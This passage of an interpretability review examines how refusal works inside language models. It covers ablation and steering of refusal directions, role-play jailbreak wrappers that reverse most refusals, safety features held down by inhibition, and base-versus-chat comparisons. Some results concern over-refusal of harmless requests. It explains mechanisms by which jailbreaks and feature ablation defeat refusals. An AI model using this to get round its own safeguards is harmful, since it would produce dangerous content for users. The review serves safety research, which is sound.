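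Networks can compensate for damage in this way on tasks unrelated to refusal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-2, an early language model, must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In the intact model, one attention head contributes 0.07 to the difference between the names' scores. After researchers remove the heads that normally perform this task, its contribution grows to 0.21, while a randomly chosen head's contribution stays near zero.

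Such backups are another reason to ablate related features together. Otherwise researchers could remove a how-to feature that contributes to refusals, see no change and wrongly conclude that it had no role. Likewise, if helpful answers stay the same after an ablation, the model may still have been using the removed features to produce them before.

However, the dormant features in Llama may not be backups for refusal. After Prakash and colleagues ablated the active features, 74 per cent of the dormant ones became active on special tokens, nearly all of them on the marker at the start of the text. That marker comes before the user's request, so the features must be responding there to the ablation itself rather than to harm in the request.

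Feature dictionaries are also hard to use at the start marker. Assogba and colleagues avoid steering on special tokens because these are generally unlike the data their dictionaries were trained on. The ablation method could add to the problem. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats an ablation as a dose whose size depends on the value that replaces the component's normal activity, and shows that setting this activity to zero can push the model outside its usual range. Some apparent repair might therefore be a reaction to an unnatural state.

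The evidence connecting dormant features to refusal is better in Gemma than in Llama. When Prakash and colleagues strengthened these features in Gemma, the model described meditation as potentially harmful, and with more steering it refused to discuss it. In Llama, the same procedure mainly produced broken text that repeated "no". Gemma's dormant features can promote refusal when researchers activate them, but it is unclear whether they normally do so.

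### Removing refusal and adding it

Researchers have generally found that removing refusal leaves most measured knowledge intact. Adding refusal can do far more damage, as it did in Phi-3 Mini. Much of this asymmetry could follow from the arithmetic of the two interventions, so it may be only weak evidence about the features involved.

In the earlier two-number example, the harmless prompt at (3, 1) had a part of length 2.6 along the refusal direction. Ablation removes only that part, so it could move the prompt by only 2.6. Steering, which adds the direction, moved the prompt by 5, and adding twice as much would move it by 10. Harmless prompts usually have less activity along this direction than harmful ones, so ablation usually changes them less, but steering adds the same chosen amount to every prompt. Steering would therefore tend to disturb ordinary answers more than ablation does, even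 if refusals and answers had no features in common.

Successful ablation is also weak evidence about what refusal depends on. Under the same rule, s = 4h + 2g − 5, a bare harmful request with h and g both equal to 1 scores 1. Removing h lowers the score to −3, so the model answers, and helpful answers stay as good as before because g is untouched. Removing g instead would lower the score to −1 and also end the refusal, even though g is a feature of ordinary answers. The experiment with h makes refusal look completely separate from ordinary answers because it removes only the part specific to refusal.

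Harm detection may be one such specific part. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction in the middle of Sarvam-30B, its effect on the probability of refusal words disappeared before the output, so a harm signal at that point was not enough to make the model write a refusal. Other parts of the model have to turn the signal into words, and removing the signal doesn't show whether those parts also write helpful answers. General traits can matter too. Zhong and Li found that a compliant persona suppressed refusal.

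Knowledge tests also measure only part of what makes answers helpful. When Assogba and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's safety score almost to its maximum, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 74.3 to 73.4. But its score for following instructions fell from 80.2 to 30.0, and the fluency of its replies to harmful requests fell from 99.8 to 6.1. The safety score was misleading as well, because it measures the absence of harmful content, and incoherent replies contain little of it.

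To complete the double dissociation, an experiment would still need to damage helpful answers and check whether refusals continue. At the strongest setting, Phi-3 Mini refused almost every unsafe prompt while its benchmark scores collapsed. This result resembles that test only superficially, because the researchers were forcing the model to refuse. Without that forcing, its refusals might not have survived the same damage.

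Helpful answers may have no compact set of features to remove, which is one obstacle to a proper test. Kazei found a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that produces a typical refusal opening, then searched all 32,768 features in the dictionary for an equivalent in wrong answers. The strongest candidates concerned topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer, and none marked wrong answers as a group. Correct answers may also be too varied to share such a feature.

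Researchers could start with small groups of features used in ordinary answers, such as those for recognising a request, laying out steps or continuing in the first person. They could weaken each group until answers to harmless requests became measurably worse, then check whether refusals weakened too. They could compare the results with those from weakening random groups of features that damaged the answers equally. If refusals weakened more with the chosen features than with the random ones, the chosen features would be helping to produce refusals. If refusals stayed just as strong, and backup features had not taken over, refusal would be able to survive damage to ordinary answering, which existing ablations have not tested.

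## Evidence from refusal under jailbreak framing

A jailbreak framing is another way to test what a refusal depends on, because some refusals survive it and others don't. If features of ordinary answers help a model keep refusing, they should matter in the refusals that survive. But most researchers have studied why refusals fail, so they usually include the surviving ones only as a comparison group.

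### Refusals that survive role-play

The role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues comes closest to the four-condition test. They took 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and wrote four role-play wrappers with professional settings, such as a historical case study. The four models tested refused between 41.0 and 99.4 per cent of the bare requests, depending on the model and the collection. With the wrappers, the average refusal rate fell to between 0 and 10.4 per cent.

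A request can count as reversed or retained only if the model refused it without a wrapper. The table combines both collections and all four wrappers, so one request can count up to four times.

| Model | Reversed refusals | Retained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,451 | 245 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,627 | 125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,625 | 175 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3,164 | 0 |

The historical wrapper accounts for 370 of the 545 retained refusals, and a wrapper about a security exercise accounts for another 145. The study's findings on retained refusals therefore come mostly from two wrappers and three models. The reversed refusals include irrelevant and empty replies as well as harmful help. For the Llama and Qwen models, only the bare requests came with a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant, which may explain some of the change.

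To see what happened inside the models, the researchers subtracted mean activity on harmless requests from mean activity on harmful ones. They did this once for bare requests, which gives r, and once for wrapped requests, which gives δ. They then calculated

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the wrapped requests differ along r as much as the bare ones do, and 0 means they don't differ along r at all. The table gives the scores for AdvBench in the last quarter of each network, at the tokens of the request and at the chat-template tokens just before the reply.

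| Model | Request, reversed | Request, retained | Reply start, reversed | Reply start, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

At the request, most of the difference in activity between harmful and harmless requests remains whether or not the model goes on to refuse. This is partly due to the architecture, because instructions after the request can't affect activity at the request. At the start of the reply, the difference shrinks both when the model refuses and when it doesn't, but it shrinks more when it doesn't. The pattern was the same on HarmBench. The gap between the two groups also remained when the researchers measured both against a common r and left out jailbreak wrappers under which the model still refused few requests.

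The retained refusals have notably low scores. The models still refused when the difference between harmful and harmless requests was about a third of its usual size. Perhaps a refusal needs a much smaller difference than a bare request produces, or perhaps something else compensates for the reduction. The subtraction would hide this other factor if it were equally strong on the harmless request in the same wrapper. In the invented example, the wrapper raises the "answer this request" feature g to 1.5 on both kinds of request, so the subtraction removes it.

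A comparison between wrappers slightly suggests that something else also affects refusal. In Llama on AdvBench, refusals that survived a military wrapper had a score of 0.15, while requests that the model stopped refusing inside the historical wrapper had a score of 0.26. If refusal depended only on what this score measures, the surviving refusals should have had the higher score. But the comparison is fragile because only five refusals survived the military wrapper and each score uses its own group's r.

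### Changing the state at the start of the reply

Chowdhury and colleagues also intervened on activity at the start of the reply. When they added the missing difference, r − δ, to wrapped harmful requests, refusal returned in every case under some settings. Removing or reversing activity along r on bare harmful requests stopped up to 96.8 per cent of refusals. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tested the directions on the same requests they used to calculate them. The effect of adding r − δ also varied greatly, and in Qwen3 it raised refusals by 100 percentage points for one wrapper and 0.2 for another. Both experiments used only requests from the reversed group, so they don't show what sustains a retained refusal.

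Another experiment tried to undo the effect of the scenario, one part of a wrapper. Adding the scenario to a bare request raised harmful compliance by 5.4 points on average in three models, but adding it to a request that already had the closing instructions raised it by 39.4. On prompts containing both parts, the researchers shifted the model's state towards its average without the scenario, using the same shift for harmful and harmless requests.

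| Model | Change in refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +59.2 points | 0.4% → 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +74.6 points | 1.2% → 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +36.1 points | 0.0% → 13.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | +13.9 points | 0.0% → 0.3% |

The researchers computed the shift from harmful requests, which the models refused more often without the scenario, so the shift contains a push towards refusal. Steering along a refusal direction was already known to make models refuse harmless requests. The result therefore does not establish that refusals and helpful answers share whatever the shift changed.

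Counting refusals is also a poor way to measure help. In one Gemma condition, a judge model marked 81.8 per cent of the original replies to wrapped harmless requests as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and 9.3 per cent as useful. After the shift, Gemma refused all of these requests, yet 43.4 per cent of its replies contained useful help, because the judge counted safe alternatives offered alongside a refusal.

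### Components that carry the effect of the wrapper

The researchers searched for particular components only in Llama and only with the security-exercise wrapper. They ran each request with and without the scenario, then copied the outputs of three attention heads at the start of the reply from the run without the scenario into the run with it. On 258 requests, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points and refusals rose by 62.8. Random groups of other heads did not reproduce this. For the closing instructions, copying the output of one MLP cut harmful compliance by 33.3 points, and copying the outputs of three other heads cut it by 29.5.

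Replacing the scenario heads barely affected answers to harmless requests in the same wrapper. The judge found useful help in 14.3 per cent of replies both before and after the replacement. However, this share was already so low that it had little room to fall, and 57.4 per cent of the original replies were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

The opposite replacement is more informative. Without the scenario, 65.1 per cent of the replies to harmless requests were useful. Copying in the heads' outputs from the version with the scenario left 64.0 per cent useful, but raised compliance with the matching harmful requests by 20.5 percentage points. So when the model mostly gave good answers to harmless requests, changing these heads hardly affected those answers but made the model comply with more harmful requests.

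This suggests that the heads matter more for refusing than for the quality of answers, but it isn't conclusive because the heads' outputs were copied, not removed. The model has to answer the harmless request with or without the scenario, so the heads may contribute the same useful information in both cases, and copying their outputs would preserve it. Researchers would have to remove the outputs to find out whether helpful answers need these heads.

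The heads' function is also unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues thought the heads might distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Copying the heads' outputs from "carry out" prompts into "analyse" prompts cut harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But copying between differently worded "analyse" prompts also changed compliance, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25.0 in another. The heads evidently respond to wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the proposed distinction.

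The main effects were similar on a separate set of 128 requests, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. However, 230 of the 258 requests had appeared in earlier parts of the project. Language models also judged the replies, and people did not check a representative sample of those judgments.

### Refusal features that lose activity

Yeo and colleagues measured individual features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they looked for features that refusal depended on. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. They called these refusal features, and they called the features particular to some categories harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Suppressing random sets a hundred times larger reduced it by only 5 and 19 per cent, so the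 harm features seem to activate the refusal features.

The researchers then took harmful requests reworded to look harmless and had GPT-4o restate them plainly. They kept the requests that the models refused when stated plainly, and compared feature activity on the two versions. The table gives the relative fall in activity on the disguised version.

| Features | Gemma, jailbreak worked | Gemma, jailbreak failed | Llama, jailbreak worked | Llama, jailbreak failed |
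|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal features | 73% | 18% | 40% | 10% |
| Harm features | 49% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

When a jailbreak failed and the model still refused, the refusal features kept 82 to 90 per cent of their activity, so the usual causes of refusal seem to have been largely intact. In the unsuccessful jailbreak traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the disguise changed which features led to the refusal. However, the 82 to 90 per cent figure covers only features that the researchers had already linked to plain refusals, so they would have missed any new features that contributed.

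Refusal features lose little activity here, while in the role-play study the difference between harmful and harmless requests falls by more than half. These results are compatible because the first measures activity on harmful requests alone, and the second compares harmful requests with harmless ones. Suppose a refusal feature has a strength of 10 on a bare harmful request and 0 on its harmless counterpart, and that a wrapper changes these to 9 and 6. The feature's activity on the harmful request has fallen by only 10 per cent, but the difference has fallen from 10 to 3. In that case the wrapper would be activating a refusal feature even around a harmless request. The two studies also used different framings and mostly different models, so testing whether this happens would require both measurements on the same replies.

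Framing can lower the activity of refusal features even when the request itself is unchanged. When Yeo and colleagues appended phrases that present a request as something like fiction, refusal-feature activity fell by 72 per cent in Gemma and 35 per cent in Llama. In one Gemma example, suppressing the harm features reduced refusal-feature activity much less after a particularly effective word was added. The framing and the loss of harm features therefore seem to act on the same later features.

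It is less certain whether these features are specific to refusal. The researchers report little or no activity on harmless prompts, which is evidence against reuse. But those prompts were general instructions, and the labels of some Llama features concern product safety, suitability for use and advertising. A harmless question about whether a remedy is safe might activate them. The researchers also favoured features that pointed along the refusal direction, which tends to exclude features shared with ordinary answers.

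### Safety features that other features hold down

Swain and Dutta (2026) argue in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that some of the inactive features missing from attribution graphs matter for refusal, because other features are suppressing them. Suppose a safety feature activates when its total input exceeds 2. On a harmful request without jailbreak framing, it receives 5 from features that promote it and −1.5 from features that inhibit it, so its total is 3.5 and it activates. If a jailbreak framing strengthens the inhibition to −4, the total falls to 1 and the feature stays inactive, even though the promoting input is still 5.

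The researchers studied five open Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about 86,000 prompts. They selected 50 candidate features in each model and set them to zero one at a time while the model processed harmful requests it had previously refused. For 78 to 100 per cent of the candidates, depending on the model, this turned a statistically significant share of refusals into compliance. Zeroing the most influential feature did so for 82.5 per cent of refusals.

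Swain and Dutta then used a program that rewrites a refused request until the model answers it. On the successful rewrites, the inhibition acting on the highest-scoring features rose two to four times, and the features' activity fell by up to 80 per cent. A rewrite changes many things at once, so they also strengthened the inhibiting features without changing the prompt. The safety features became less active and the model complied more often with related harmful requests, whereas strengthening random features had no such effect. This is better evidence than the rewrites that inhibition can cause a jailbreak.

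Their method of ranking suppressed features has a flaw, however. Each feature's score is

score = z(drive) × z(suppression) × criticality

where drive is how strongly refused prompts push the feature towards activity, suppression is how strongly other features hold it down, and criticality is the share of refusals that change when it is removed. Each z counts standard deviations above or below the average for the validated features. The researchers say that the score is high only when all three quantities are high. But a feature with both z values at −2 and a criticality of 0.5 scores 2, exactly like one with both at +2. A high score doesn't by itself show that a feature is strongly suppressed. The experiments that set features to zero don't depend on this score.

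To avoid general-purpose features, Swain and Dutta also discard those that are similarly active on refused and benign prompts. This excludes the most obvious candidates for reuse, so they can show that refusal needs some fairly specific features, but not that it needs only these.

Their account still gives ordinary features a role. In their illustration, presenting a request as fiction activates story features, which inhibit a safety feature. The same story features would presumably help the model write a harmless story. If they can switch off a refusal, then refusal isn't isolated from ordinary features, but this isn't feature reuse, because the story features work against the refusal.

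### Telling suppression from reuse

If jailbreaks work by suppressing features dedicated to refusal, a model will still refuse when the framing leaves enough of those features active. If refusal also reuses features that support helpful answers, whether the model still refuses depends on those features too.

The invented rule from earlier, s = 4h + 2g − 5, helps compare these accounts. Here h is the activity of dedicated refusal features, which equals 1 on a plain harmful request, and the "answer this request" feature g stays at 1. The losses that Yeo and colleagues measured then give the following scores.

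| Jailbreak | h | s | Reply under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, worked | 0.27 | −1.92 | Answer |
| Gemma, failed | 0.82 | 0.28 | Refusal |
| Llama, worked | 0.60 | −0.60 | Answer |
| Llama, failed | 0.90 | 0.60 | Refusal |

The rule gives the right reply in all four cases without any change in g. Suppression could therefore explain which jailbreaks work, and the framing need not strengthen any ordinary feature for the other refusals to survive. But if g fell to 0, the two surviving refusals would score −1.72 and −1.40, and the model would answer. Measuring only the dedicated features would miss this steady contribution.

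Ablating the dedicated refusal features wouldn't distinguish the accounts either. Researchers could distinguish them by running the missing half of the double dissociation, which means weakening the features of harmless answers inside the jailbreak wrapper and checking whether the refusals that persist there also fail. Repeating the experiment with the dedicated features held at their original strength would show whether the ordinary features had been acting through them.

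In a second test, for refusals that the jailbreak framing reversed, researchers could restore the dedicated features to their strength on the bare request while leaving everything else as it was under the framing. If that reliably brought back the refusal, suppression of those features would be enough to explain the jailbreak. If it didn't, something else in the model's response to the framing would also have to change for the refusal to return.

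None of these studies measures features of helpful replies inside retained refusals. Chowdhury and colleagues have the retained refusals and the matching harmless answers, but they measured whole states, heads and MLPs instead of features. Yeo and colleagues measured features on failed jailbreaks, but only those for refusal and harm. Combining the two designs should be feasible because public dictionaries exist for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These two models together produced 370 of the retained refusals in the role-play study.

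### Adding and removing a compliant persona

A framing might also leave the refusal features active but stop them from affecting the reply. Zhong and Li tested this with steering instead of jailbreak prompts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B contrasting instructions about being compliant, and took the difference in mean activity between the two sets as a persona direction. They then added this direction at a late layer while the models answered 313 harmful prompts.

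A second intervention removed all activity along the persona direction, either at the layer where the researchers had added that direction or later in the model. The table gives the percentages of replies that refused, complied or were degenerate (incoherent or only partly responsive).

| Condition | Llama: refused / complied / degenerate | Qwen: refused / complied / degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4 / 1.0 / 1.6 | 69.0 / 5.1 / 25.9 |
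| Persona added | 1.6 / 42.2 / 56.2 | 31.9 / 30.0 / 38.0 |
| Persona removed at the same layer | 96.8 / 1.6 / 1.6 | 67.1 / 6.4 / 26.5 |
| Persona removed two layers later | 85.9 / 10.2 / 3.8 | 75.7 / 12.8 / 11.5 |
| Persona removed four layers later | 49.8 / 18.8 / 31.3 | 38.3 / 27.8 / 33.9 |
| Random direction removed two layers later | 1.6 / 44.4 / 54.0 | 32.3 / 30.4 / 37.4 |

The persona had a smaller effect in Qwen than in Llama, and a quarter of Qwen's replies were degenerate even before steering.

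The 96.8 per cent that Zhong and Li emphasise is the less informative figure. Adding a vector along a direction and then immediately removing everything along that direction deletes the addition, whatever its size. The result is the same as removing the persona direction from an unsteered model. Nearly normal behaviour is therefore expected, and it mainly shows that the manipulation was undone.

The 85.9 per cent result is more informative because two layers had already processed the altered activity. Removing the persona direction after those layers still restored most refusals, while removing a random direction left the rate at 1.6 per cent. So most of the effect must still have depended on activity along the persona direction at that point. Removing the direction two layers later restored only about half of the refusals, presumably because the persona had by then changed activity along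 other directions.

The researchers also removed the direction two layers before adding the persona, and refusals in Llama stayed at 1.9 per cent. They take this as evidence that the effect belongs to a particular band of late layers. But the persona hadn't been added yet, so it couldn't have been removed, and the result is no evidence of where the persona acts.

They also added the refusal direction alongside the persona. When they added it at an early layer, Llama refused only 2.6 per cent of prompts. It refused 42.8 per cent when they added it at one late layer and 65.5 per cent when they added it at two. They conclude that the persona blocks refusal after the model has computed it.

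The early result only weakly supports that conclusion. The researchers classed 95.8 per cent of those replies as compliance, yet a judge that rates how useful replies are for causing harm gave them an average of 0.8 out of 100. Llama Guard 3 classified 98.1 per cent of them as unsafe, but Yeo and colleagues found that it often classifies nonsense as unsafe. Adding the refusal direction early may simply have made the replies incoherent, and Zhong and Li suggest that it introduces a separate kind of failure.

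The researchers also compared the refusal direction with an assistant direction, which they took from the difference between prompts that bring out the default assistant and prompts that disrupt it. The cosine between the two directions was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen, so they are nearly at right angles. The results therefore show that refusal can depend on persona, but they provide no evidence that refusal and the default assistant share a representation.

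The cosine between the compliant persona direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li infer that the persona doesn't simply cancel the refusal signal. But small cosines aren't enough to show this, because the effect also depends on the vectors' lengths. For example, adding a vector of length 10 at a cosine of −0.28 lowers activity along the refusal direction by 2.8, which could matter if the signal is weak. Partial cancellation would also help explain why adding the refusal direction back at a late layer works.

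Steering is only a rough model of role-play. It adds the same vector at every token from one layer onwards, while a jailbreak prompt affects every layer and changes different tokens in different ways. The persona direction may also be narrower than its name suggests, because the researchers extracted it using questions such as one asking for plain facts without warnings. It could mostly represent a willingness to leave out caveats and refusals, which a role-played historian or officer need not have.

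The prompts from the role-play study could test whether real framings work in the same way. If they do, activity along the compliant direction should rise more when the framing turns a refusal into compliance than when the model still refuses, and removing only that increase should make the model refuse again. Testing harmless requests in the same framings would show whether role-play itself causes the increase, and whether removing the increase makes the answers less useful.

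## Evidence from comparing models before and after training

A chat model is trained from a base model, so researchers can compare the two to see what training changed. The recruitment account predicts that the features behind refusal already exist in the base model. Features with no counterpart there would suggest that training created new ones. A feature from the base model may play no role in helpful answers, but it had some use before the model was trained to refuse, which makes it a better candidate for reuse.

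### Base-model dictionaries in chat models

Galichin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. The share of the activity that the autoencoders left unexplained rose by only 7 to 9 per cent. It should have risen much more if chat training had created many new features. Most of the rise came from the change of text, with about 5 per cent appearing when the base models read chat conversations instead of web pages, and another 2 to 3 per cent when the chat models read the conversations. Autoencoders trained on the chat models still did better, although they had seen only a quarter as much text, so the chat models may contain something that the base-model autoencoders miss.

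The dictionaries might also transfer well only because chat training barely changes a model's activity. To check this, the researchers looked at the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens on which the two models differed most. Of the features active in either model on those tokens, only 10 to 50 per cent were active in both. The researchers take this as evidence of feature drift. But the dictionaries' squared error on the chat model was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models, and new features could account for some of that error. The researchers also used text from ordinary web pages, which doesn't contain requests for a model to refuse.

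Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B. In both the chat model and the base model, they measured how much more active each base-dictionary feature was on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They then combined the features with the largest differences to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible.

| Number of features | Cosine, features chosen in the chat model | Cosine, features chosen in the base model |
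|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

A cosine of 0.51 means the 64 features account for 0.51², or 26 per cent, of the direction's squared length. This is well above chance, since 64 random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would account for about 3 per cent.

Ablating the rebuilt direction cut safe replies to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent, as did ablating the original direction. Adding the rebuilt direction made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The 64 features chosen in the base model had much weaker effects. Ablating their combined direction left about 70 per cent of replies safe, and adding it produced refusals less than 5 per cent of the time. Only five features appeared in both lists of 64, which Galichin and colleagues take as evidence that chat training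 put different existing features to use.

### What the rebuilt direction can show

A base dictionary cannot show a new feature, because it describes all activity using the base model's features. Suppose the base model has two features at right angles, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and safety training creates a refusal feature at (0.6, 0.8). The dictionary will describe this feature as 0.6 of d₁ plus 0.8 of d₂. The two old features will seem to fire on different inputs than before, even though the chat model is using one new direction.

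The refusal direction can be written as a weighted sum of features plus a remainder. Some success in rebuilding it is almost inevitable, because a dictionary that describes the chat model well will capture much of the direction with enough features, wherever the direction came from. The interventions are better evidence because they show that the part of the direction within these 64 features can control refusal.

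The other 74 per cent of the squared length could be more old features, new ones or both. Some of the gap may also come from the choice of training text. Galichin and colleagues cite Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda (2024), who found that base-model dictionaries trained on chat-style text could approximate refusal directions.

The small overlap between the two lists is hard to interpret. In the chat model, the researchers measured activity at the last token of the chat template. The base model has no template, so they measured it at a line break after the instruction. Some features may differ between the lists because of the format rather than training. Running the chat model without its template would show how much the format matters.

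Even if all 64 features were already in the base model, they may contribute nothing to helpful answers. A base model might use a feature for poison to continue crime novels, and the chat model might use it only to refuse. The paper doesn't label the 64 features or ablate them during ordinary answers. Its selection method, like others of its kind, also misses features that are equally active on harmful and harmless requests. The experiment therefore supports the reuse of pretrained concepts, which is a weaker claim than feature reuse as defined here.

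### Features found only in chat models

Other comparisons have found features that seem to be new. Galichin and colleagues cite Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), who used crosscoders to find concepts specific to fine-tuned models, including tool use and apology. They also cite Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), who trained a dictionary on the differences between the two models' activity and isolated features for refusal. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* found that some chat-only refusal features remained after correcting for features wrongly identified as chat-only.

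These answers depend partly on the method. A crosscoder is the fairer test because it can represent both old features and changes. A base dictionary can represent only the old features, and a dictionary of differences can represent only the changes.

The findings are compatible if different stages of refusal have different origins. Safety training might keep the base model's harm features and add new ones that connect them to a refusal, since representing an assistant about to refuse a user would be less useful to a base model. Researchers could test this by ablating the inherited and chat-only features separately and measuring the effects on refusals and helpful answers.

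### Refusal in base models

Base models do refuse some requests, although Galichin and colleagues describe refusal as absent from them. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeEvo* that the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refused 55 and 61 per cent of the harmful requests in one test set. One plausible reason is that the web text used for training now includes many chatbot replies.

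Yu and colleagues asked whether a small part of each model produces these refusals. They worked with neurons, the individual numbers that an MLP computes, which have the advantage of being the same units before and after training. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do.

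In the search, Yu and colleagues gave every neuron an on-off switch and kept the model's weights fixed. They trained the switches so that the model would refuse harmful requests when only the selected neurons were on and give harmful answers when only the others were on. A penalty kept the selection small, and the selected neurons, which they call a refusal circuit, made up less than 1 per cent of the neurons in each model.

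With the other MLP neurons off, all three models in the study refused every harmful request in a separate test. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers don't report whether the models also refused harmless requests. A model that has lost 99 per cent of its MLP neurons may apologise whatever the user asks. The search is also a kind of training, and Llama's switches, about a million of them, give it plenty of freedom to fit short, repetitive replies even if the base model had no refusal mechanism.

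Switching off the circuit in the otherwise intact model is a better test. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused and the percentage that it answered harmfully.

| Model | Intact: refused / harmful | Circuit off: refused / harmful | Random neurons off: refused / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.4 / 48.4 | 0.0 / 91.2 | 37.7 / 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 / 32.7 | 0.6 / 88.7 | 22.6 / 64.2 |
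| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.9 / 42.1 | 0.6 / 88.1 | 42.1 / 35.2 |

The result is clearest for Llama. Qwen lost most of its refusals even when the researchers switched off random neurons, so general damage to the model may explain much of the effect in Qwen. The Mistral result comes from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so it is poor evidence about base models. The researchers also do not report testing whether switching off the circuit made ordinary answers worse, so its neurons could serve both refusals and ordinary answers.

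They next trained the Llama base model to refuse and repeated the search at successive checkpoints. They measured the similarity between two circuits as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. This similarity was about 0.60 between the base model's circuit and those found after several rounds of training, which suggests that training modified an existing mechanism.

However, each search started from the circuit at the previous checkpoint, which favours similar results. When the researchers ran independent searches at one checkpoint, the similarity averaged only 0.26. Two circuits of equal size share about 41 per cent of their neurons at that similarity, compared with 75 per cent at 0.60. The starting point of the search evidently has a large effect on which neurons it finds, so we can't infer from the 0.60 similarity how much of the original mechanism remained.

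The independent circuits still shared far more neurons than random selections would. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons may serve basic language abilities. If so, they would fit the weak reading of reuse, but Yu and colleagues didn't test what these neurons do in helpful answers.

### Confining safety training to a few neurons

Yu and colleagues then asked whether training could strengthen refusal without affecting anything else. They compared updating the whole network with updating only the circuit's weights, or only the weights of an equal number of random neurons. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B after training on example refusals. The borderline requests come from XSTest, a set of safe requests that look dangerous and similar-looking unsafe ones.

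| Weights updated | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, borderline | Safe borderline requests refused | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 64.5% | 0.8% | 50.3 | 65.4 |
| Throughout the network | 17.0% | 50.5% | 18.8% | 45.8 | 63.8 |
| Random neurons | 18.9% | not reported | 2.8% | 49.1 | 64.5 |
| Refusal circuit | 5.7% | 62.0% | 1.6% | 48.9 | 64.9 |

Training only the circuit made the model safer on HarmBench and kept its scores in mathematics and general knowledge close to their original level. But training random neurons preserved those scores about as well, so ordinary abilities seem to survive because the training changes few weights, regardless of which ones. The choice of neurons matters more for refusal. Over four training runs, an average of 5.5 per cent of answers on HarmBench were harmful after training the circuit, compared with 20.3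 per cent after training random neurons.

The circuit-trained model may have a low rate of false refusals only because it refuses few borderline requests of any kind, safe or unsafe. On unsafe borderline requests, it gave harmful answers almost as often as before training.

These results suggest that developers could train a model so that refusal largely has its own weights. Ordinary safety training changes weights throughout the network, so commercial chat models may be quite different. Separate weights also wouldn't imply separate features, because the neurons in the circuit still receive the residual stream, including any information about the topic or the user's instructions that the rest of the model uses to write helpful answers.

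### Which weights carry refusal

Another way to find the weights behind refusal is to copy weights from a model that refuses into one that doesn't. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and a version of it with additional safety training. They tested the resulting hybrids on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all of which the original model answered and the safety-trained model refused. Safety training had therefore caused a false refusal on every one of the harmless requests.

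| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the network | 44 | 7 |

The MLP weights restored far more refusals than the attention weights did, perhaps partly because MLPs hold several times as many weights in models of this design. The MLP weights also brought back a third of the false refusals, and Zong and colleagues conclude that correct and false refusals can't be cleanly separated at this level. But the share of correct refusals that returned was nearly twice as high, so the weights behind the two don't overlap completely.

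Attention may also contribute to more than the 8 refusals that its weights restored alone. The safety-trained model refused all 100 harmful requests, but at least 31 of those refusals did not return when the researchers copied only the attention weights or only the MLP weights, so they must depend on some combination. The MLP weights also interacted with one another. When the researchers copied them in groups of four layers, the best single group restored 13 refusals and six groups together restored 64, but adding the seventh lowered the number to 61.

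The study did not measure the quality of helpful answers, so it can't show whether the same weights support them. It also doesn't cleanly compare base and chat models, because the DeepSeek model had already received training in reasoning. A second pair consisted of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained model made from the chat version, so the copied weights reflected ordinary chat training as well as safety training.

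Methods that look for neurons changed by training can also miss neurons that refusals reuse. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) selected the neurons whose activity differed most between aligned and unaligned models, then copied their activity to test its effect on safety. If a neuron contributes equally to answers before training and to refusals afterwards, its activity may not change, and this method would miss it. A method that tracks changes in weights could miss it too, because training can change how the model uses a neuron's output without changing the neuron.

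### Helpful-assistant features and misbehaviour

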